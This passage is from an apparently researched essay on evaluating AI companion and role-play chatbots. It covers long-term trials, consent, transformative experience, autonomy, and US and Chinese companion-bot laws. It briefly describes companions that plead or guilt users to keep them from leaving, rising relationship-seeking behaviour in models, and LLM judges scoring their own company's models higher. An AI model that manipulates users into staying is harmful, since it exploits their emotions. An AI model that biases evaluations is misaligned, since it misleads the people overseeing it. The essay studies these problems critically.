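The team can't make participants play, and if 20% of the first group never open the frightening mode, its effect on the group average shrinks. The team should still compare everyone as assigned, but it can then estimate the effect on players by dividing the difference between the groups by the share who played. If 80% played, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations suggests an effect of 0.10 on the players. Detecting that effect would take about 2,450 answers per group, compared with 1,570 if everyone in the first group played.

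After release, the company can no longer make people wait, but it can choose at random who sees an invitation to try the mode. Suppose 30% of invited users play it, compared with 10% of the others. If the invited group later scores 0.02 standard deviations higher for symptoms, the estimated effect on those who played because of the invitation is:

0.02 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10 standard deviations

This works only if the invitation affects people's symptoms solely by getting them to play. Detecting an effect of that size also takes about 39,000 answers per group, which a company with millions of users could collect. But the result would not apply to enthusiasts who would have played without an invitation, and they may be the people most at risk.

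Companies often test features on users without telling them. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. An opt-in sample would be less representative, but people who have agreed to take part are more likely to answer a survey a year later.

### Privacy, delay and conflicts of interest

A study like this would collect very private information. Records that link a woman's kidnapping scenes to her trauma symptoms could seriously harm her if they leaked. The company could reduce the risk by storing only the classifiers' labels, as Phang and colleagues did, and by leaving the survey answers with a university.

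Privacy protections also make lasting effects harder to study. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who lost touch with reality in one conversation had recovered by the next. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team had to use conversations users had rated to study trends over a year. Asking a smaller number of users for permission to link their records seems better than keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely.

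The study would also be slow. Counting the first stage and six months of enrollment, the main result would arrive after about a year and the final survey after 21 months. By then, the company would probably have replaced the underlying model. Tests with simulated users could show whether the new version is more frightening or worse at stopping when asked. If it behaves much the same, the old results are still a reasonable guide; otherwise, the company would need at least a smaller new trial.

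Waiting a year would deprive people of something they might enjoy and benefit from. For a mode designed to frighten people, that delay seems justified to find out whether it harms 2% of them. It would be excessive for a small change to a chatbot's tone, where a simulation and a short trial might be enough. A company could instead release the mode after the three-month results, but people in the waiting group might then open new accounts to get it, which would weaken the twelve-month comparison.

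The most serious objection is that the company would be judging its own product. OpenAI used language models to grade its updated GPT-5 on emotional reliance and mental health, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes newer OpenAI tests that simulate extended conversations. Sharma and colleagues used a Claude model to classify conversations with Claude. Language models can favor related models. Liu and colleagues found that judges in CompanionBench scored models from their own company about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher.

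Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's finding that users liked potentially disempowering conversations, but outsiders can rarely check the results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is public about how chatbots behave across their millions of users.

For the role-play study, the company could pay a university to assign the groups, hold the data and publish the results whatever they show. The company would still control the product and could decline to pay for another study. A regulator could require one, but it would need to apply the same rule to competitors, or the most careful company would be the only one to wait for results.

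## Consent to an experience whose effects may last

Before a company tests a frightening role-play mode, it asks participants to agree to the study. After release, users just open the mode, and the closest they come to consenting is accepting the terms of service. Both groups agree to the sessions, but it is less clear whether they have also agreed to the effects the sessions may have on them six months later.

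### The conditions of informed consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent* describes it as agreement by someone who has the relevant information, chooses freely and is capable of deciding. In medicine and research, informed consent permits something that would otherwise wrong a person, such as cutting them open. People must also be free to change their minds.

The conditions for consent are still a useful test of what someone has agreed to when she downloads a companion app. She is using a product rather than having an operation, and we don't ask people to sign a form before they read an upsetting novel. But a companion adapts to its user for months and may change how she feels about other people.

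Disclosure is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can accurately disclose a risk that nobody has measured. Facilitators who offered psychological debriefing in good faith could not have warned people about the possible harm that trials later found. A company can still be specific about what it doesn't know. A notice for a horror role-play might explain that researchers found no average effect a month after one ordinary conversation, but that they haven't followed people who play violent scenes every week. That would be more informative than "may affect your mental health," which is true of almost anything.

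Consent doesn't require full understanding. A patient can agree to an anesthetic without knowing how it works, and Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if a person hasn't understood everything the other party ought to disclose. But the person does need to understand anything that would change their decision. With an AI companion, that might include the chance of wanting it more while enjoying it less. It is also hard to know when to warn people about emotional reliance. Someone who drifts from asking about a cover letter to discussing a divorce may never notice a moment when the warning seems relevant. The company could show one when the conversations turn personal, but only if it monitors them closely enough to detect the change.

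People can also lose the capacity to consent partway through an experience. Marloth, Deane-Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation and prevention of real risks of virtual environments in psychiatry*, discuss patients who lose track of what is real during a virtual reality session. Such patients may no longer be able to decide whether to continue, and it is unclear whether their earlier agreement still counts. Marloth and colleagues recommend treating consent as a continuing conversation and generally stopping when in doubt. Patient and clinician could also discuss the possibility beforehand and, where the law allows, name someone to decide on the patient's behalf. Usually nobody is watching a user who starts a conspiracy story with a chatbot for fun and believes it by the third week, and his agreement on the first day is a poor guide to what he would want by then.

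A lonely person can still choose freely to use a companion app, just as a hungry person can choose freely to buy lunch, but pressure from the product can make the choice involuntary. If the app responds to "goodbye" by pleading that it will be miserable alone, and a woman stays for another hour out of guilt, the app has manipulated her even though she could have closed it.

The freedom to withdraw also protects people less than it seems to, because a user who closes the app may still have nightmares, new habits or fewer friends. Surgery is often irreversible too, but surgeons explain that in advance. Sometimes leaving is painful. Marloth and colleagues think clinicians should stop when a patient asks, unless stopping abruptly could cause harm, in which case a break to talk may help. That exception is reasonable for a therapist who knows the patient, but a company that profits from continued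 use could easily abuse it.

Users also cannot take back what they have disclosed. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI. According to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and the states want protections in any sale. Someone who confided in a character in 2023 could not have known who would own the conversation three years later.

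### When the experience changes what people want

People normally use their current preferences to decide whether they want something, but an AI companion may change those preferences. In the month-long UK trial, relationship-seeking chatbots increased participants' desire for future AI companionship by about six points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues measured this in the final session, so we can't tell from this result whether the change lasted.

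Six points is a modest shift, but chatbots are changing too. The same team had a language model rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the trial's neutral setting to the setting that produced the most attachment. If friendly chatbots make people want friendly chatbots, companies will respond to demand they partly created, and rising sales won't show that users are better off.

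Approval after the fact has a similar weakness. Suppose Anna, who would have been less lonely without her companion, now says she is glad she downloaded it. She may have learned something, such as that talking to a chatbot is more fun than she expected. Her approval would then be good evidence, because it would reflect a corrected mistake. But she may instead have lowered her expectations of other people, or become so attached that she can't wish the companion away. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of reasoning in 2009. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but that doesn't show that getting pregnant then was a good idea.

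Without the AI companion, Anna would have made friends and been glad to have them. If she would approve of whichever life she ended up living, we can't use her approval to judge which was better for her. Regret isn't conclusive either, since someone might regret using a helpful companion only because a relative laughed at it.

Chatbots that imitate a dead person make approval even harder to interpret. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that relationships help form a person's values and sense of who they are, and that relationships with such replicas could do so too. A replica of a widow's husband might help her keep up commitments the couple shared, or it might stop her from adjusting to life without him. In the second case, she could approve of the replica because it had preserved the outlook she was using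 to judge it.

This is a philosophical argument, and there is little direct evidence on how AI companions change people's values. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite research in which some Replika users changed their habits on the chatbot's advice. They caution, however, that most studies in the field have used small convenience samples or current users who volunteered.

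Researchers could test people's approval rather than simply accept it. They could ask people beforehand what would count as a good result, then measure it. They could also ask whether people would make the same choice again, both during use and after several months without the companion. If people still approve after the break, and the result matches what they originally hoped for, their approval is much stronger evidence than a five-star review.

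### L. A. Paul on transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people can't make some choices rationally in the usual way. In a later summary, Paul (2019) imagines an invitation to become a vampire. A friend who has accepted explains that you can't know what it is like until you become one. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, writes that people who have a transformative experience learn something they could not have learned without it, and their point of view changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example, which makes the idea relevant to AI romance.

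Both changes cause trouble for the standard account of rational choice. On that account, a person considers each possible outcome of an option, multiplies its value by its probability and adds up the results:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Someone who has never been a vampire, or a parent, can't assign a value to what it would be like. The experience will also change her preferences, so she has to choose between her current values and her later ones, with no obvious rule for doing so. Paul's solution is to decide instead by asking whether we want to discover what that life is like and who we would become.

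Many critics reply that other people's experience can supply the missing values. A couple deciding whether to have children can look at how satisfied similar parents are. Paul answers that an average may not apply to them, and that relying on it would mean setting aside their own perspective on their lives. The reply also has a practical problem with AI companions, because few studies have followed users long enough to provide an average.

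Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows, by combining experiences they have already had. This seems right for most uses of AI. Anyone who has texted a friend late at night or been absorbed in a romance novel has some idea of what using an AI companion might be like.

Richard Pettigrew accepts that preferences change and proposes a weighted average of them. Suppose Anna now gives a life of evenings with her neighbors 6 out of 10 and a life with an AI companion 3. If she gets to know the neighbors, she will still give that life a 6. If she spends a year with the companion, she will come to give that life an 8. When her present view has a weight of w, the value of the companion is:

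3w + 8(1 − w)

With equal weights, this comes to 5.5, so she should choose the neighbors. If her present view has a weight below 0.4, she should choose the companion. No trial can determine which weight she should use. It also seems wrong to give full weight to a preference that a company designed its product to create, because people would then have more reason to buy a product if it was better at changing them.

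*Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that a transformative experience can build up gradually over a long time, which describes companion use better than a sudden change does. This is partly reassuring, since Anna can stop on any evening. But her preferences are slightly different each time she decides, so she could end up with a life she would once have refused without making any choice that seemed wrong at the time. She could protect herself by setting a limit in advance, such as taking a month off if she goes two weeks without seeing a friend.

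The practical lesson of Paul's argument is that a list of side effects leaves out how the user's own standards might change, which may matter to the decision. Consent to an AI companion can still be valid. People validly agree to marry without knowing what marriage will be like, and most chatbot conversations don't transform anyone.

### What psychedelic therapists tell patients

Psychedelic therapy raises the same problems in a more extreme form. The effects of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, last about six hours, and nobody can withdraw halfway through. The drug may also change people for much longer. In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that volunteers who had a mystical experience on psilocybin scored higher on the personality trait openness, and still did more than a year later. The study compared these scores with the volunteers' own earlier ones, so other causes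 are possible. William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that therapists should tell patients about possible shifts in personality and values as well as the usual medical risks.

The consent process typically takes several meetings. Before the patient takes the drug, the therapist and patient discuss what might happen and agree on limits, such as whether the therapist may hold the patient's hand. They set these limits in advance because a patient under the influence can't reliably renegotiate them. After the session, they meet to talk about the experience and how the patient is coping.

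Limits protect patients only if someone enforces them. Video from a 2015 Canadian trial of MDMA therapy showed two therapists cuddling and pinning down a distressed patient.

### Consent in virtual reality

Under Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger's 2016 code of conduct for virtual reality, researchers should not run an experiment if they can foresee that it will cause serious or lasting harm. Consent forms should also state explicitly that immersive virtual reality can have lasting effects on behavior and that some risks may be unknown. This warning was sensible when almost no follow-up studies existed. A form written today could also mention the reassuring average result from the long-term study of simulated suicide.

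Parsons advises clinicians in more detail, recommending that they describe the side effects and the alternatives and explain that anxiety may rise at first. He also warns about patients who expect more from virtual reality than the evidence supports. A patient who believes that virtual reality must work better than talk therapy hasn't understood the choice, even if the therapist has described every risk.

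Marloth and colleagues are particularly concerned about changes that outlast the session. In the Proteus effect, people begin to act in keeping with their virtual body, for example more confidently in a taller one, and this can continue for some time after they take off the headset. A therapist who wants to use the effect should tell the patient first. Patients should also hear that knowledge of long-term effects is limited. Marloth and colleagues would screen patients to give closer support to those who need it, not to exclude them, and would have therapists talk with patients before and after exposure. They acknowledge that many of the risks they discuss are speculative.

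A role-play service could easily copy much of this. Before a violent scene, the user could list topics to avoid, choose a stop word and set a maximum length. The service could start with milder scenes, ask again before each more intense one and check in with the user the next day. Researchers would still have to test whether these steps reduce harm. The debriefing trials are a reason to keep the check-in short and optional, and to avoid making anyone relive the scene.

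### How AI trials handled consent and the end of access

Review bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford approved the study by Kirk and colleagues, and participants gave informed consent. Every conversation included a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. The team gave participants educational material each week. At the end, 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

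These results suggest that conversations about politics or personal life seldom caused obvious distress at the time. A button can't detect distress that begins the next morning, or dependence that feels like fondness. People's enjoyment of a study also doesn't show that it benefited them.

Other teams needed more active safeguards because their participants or content carried more risk. Therabot's staff stepped in over safety concerns, and the researchers who simulated suicide assessed every student's risk before the student left.

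Researchers can cause participants a loss by ending a study. In the UK trial, separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international statement of medical research ethics, researchers should plan before a trial for participants who will still need a treatment that has helped them, and explain those plans when seeking consent. Before agreeing to a companion study, people should at least know its end date and whether they can keep the chatbot or a copy of their conversations.

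Researchers can't measure what remains after use stops if everyone keeps the companion, though letting them keep it might be kinder. As a compromise, researchers could give participants a named person to contact and check on them after a week and again after a month. These check-ins could also collect the follow-up data that most trials lack. Telling participants in advance that their access will end may increase their distress as the date approaches, but researchers can still compare the groups fairly if every group gets the same warning.

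### The case for leaving adults free to choose

Adults don't need proof of safety before they do things much riskier than having an immersive interaction with an AI. They climb Himalayan peaks, watch films that give them nightmares and marry people their friends distrust. John Stuart Mill held that the individual is sovereign "over his own body and mind". A common defense of this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people usually know best what is good for them and care about it more than any expert does.

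The argument is particularly strong for AI companions. The average effects measured so far are mostly small, and many users describe real comfort. People with few friends would lose the most from a ban, and they may be tired of others deciding what is good for them. We would not forbid a lonely person to make a friend until researchers had followed similar friendships for a year. Some people also want an experience to change them, and a rule that allowed only experiences shown to leave people unchanged would exclude much of religion, travel and love.

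Using an AI companion differs from climbing a mountain because climbers know roughly how many people die on a given route, and a mountain doesn't adapt to keep them there. A companion may adapt to keep its users, and its maker may earn more if they find it hard to leave. A human friend can be manipulative too, but doesn't test versions of a tactic on a million people and keep the one that works best. These differences justify duties on companies much more than limits on users.

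Mill's position also allows some intervention. He would have let an official seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger was uncertain and the man knew about it, Mill thought he should be free to cross.

### Warning, delay, restriction and prohibition

The objection applies with different force to different measures, because some cost users far more than others.

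| Measure | Example | Cost to adult users | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice before violent scenes that long-term effects are unknown | A few seconds and perhaps some needless worry | A plausible risk |
| Delay | A year of testing before a company releases a frightening mode | Waiting for something that may be harmless or helpful | A plausible risk of serious harm that testing could detect |
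| Restriction | A ban on companions that plead with users who try to leave | Small for most users, larger for those who enjoy a clingy character | Evidence that the design manipulates or harms people |
| Prohibition | No romantic companions for anyone | Loss of the whole experience | Strong evidence of severe harm that milder measures can't prevent |

On present evidence, prohibiting AI companions for adults would unjustifiably restrict their autonomy. An accurate warning raises little such concern, because it gives people more information to choose with. However, people soon ignore a vague warning that appears every day, and an alarming one might lead someone to mistake ordinary sadness for lasting damage.

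Restrictions are easier to defend if adults can switch them off. A default limit of an hour a night would help a user who keeps staying up later than she means to, and other users could remove it in the settings. Delaying a product's release is harder to judge because nobody knows beforehand whether the wait will prevent harm or only postpone a benefit. The case for delay is strongest when an intense product would otherwise reach millions of people at once.

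### Minors and people in crisis

Mill did not extend his principle to children, and parents usually consent for them, but children's own views still matter. Parsons points out that the American Psychological Association's ethics code asks clinicians to seek agreement, known as assent, even from patients who can't legally consent. A rule for AI companions could reasonably give a 16-year-old more freedom than a 9-year-old. Strict limits have drawbacks at any age, because some teenagers may have nobody else to talk to.

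An adult in crisis has the same rights as any other adult but may be temporarily unable to use them well, so any restriction should also be temporary. If a woman who has just been assaulted asks a chatbot to play her attacker, it could decline that night but keep talking to her and help her reach someone she trusts. Ending the conversation might remove her only support at that hour.

### What companion laws require

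Most of the new laws concern warnings, minors and suicide. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and video game characters that can discuss only the game. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

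When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in 12 US states. As of September 2026, the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Most also require protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that several states, including Oregon and Washington,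 let individuals sue providers directly.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that in September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, address dependence in users of all ages. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not induce emotional dependency or design a service to replace real social interaction. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must give users an easy way to leave and may not prolong the conversation to stop them. A provider that closes a service must give advance notice where possible,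 which addresses part of the harm that Replika's users experienced. The rules ban virtual partners and family members for all minors. An article in Just Security argues that the US should also treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages.

The Chinese fines are small for a large company, at most about $30,000 even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. But authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

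Some enforcement relies on older consumer law. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI over its public claims that ChatGPT was safe, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Such cases could indirectly increase the need for evidence, because a company that advertises safety may have to show what it tested. The attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy pointed out that the company's limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

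### Whether any law asks for evidence on lasting effects

None of these laws clearly requires a company to find out how users are doing after they stop using its product. The closest provisions concern safety procedures or what happens during use.

| Law | Required evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and annual reports from July 2027 on crisis referrals and protocols | Other outcomes, and any follow-up of users |
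| Oregon, from January 2027 | Clinical best practices for helping users who remain suicidal after a referral | Whether those users recover |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Under proposed rules, the attorney general would consider a provider's testing and monitoring of safeguards for minors | Effects on adults, and effects after use ends |
| China | Safety assessments before launch, after major changes and at certain user numbers | How users fare later |

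Tobey and colleagues mention only Oregon and Hawaii as referring to clinical practice or evidence-based methods, but California's law also does so in a narrow clause. An operator could satisfy that clause by detecting suicidal messages accurately, without learning whether its companion made anyone more or less suicidal. The annual count of crisis referrals won't show this either, because it could rise if the app gained users or its detector improved.

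Colorado's proposed rules come closer to making compliance depend on whether safeguards work. The state's law requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence or isolate minors from real-world support. In judging compliance, the attorney general would consider how effective the safeguards were and how well the provider tested and monitored them. A provider could do all of this testing and monitoring with simulated users and classifiers, which measure the chatbot's conduct. The public could comment on the proposed rules until October 26, 2026.

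China's assessments must cover how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider responds to emergencies. Hours of use alone can't show whether a companion has helped or harmed someone. China and California also require reminders after two or three hours of use, but neither law requires anyone to test whether the reminders lead people to stop, or whether stopping leaves them better off.

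A legislature seeking evidence of lasting effects could borrow China's threshold of one million registered users and require services above that size to survey a random sample of new users when they join and again six months after they stop using the service. An independent group would publish the results. Without a comparison group, the survey couldn't prove that the companion had caused any change, but it could show which changes deserved a randomized trial. It could also give later users more information than a notice that the effects are unknown.
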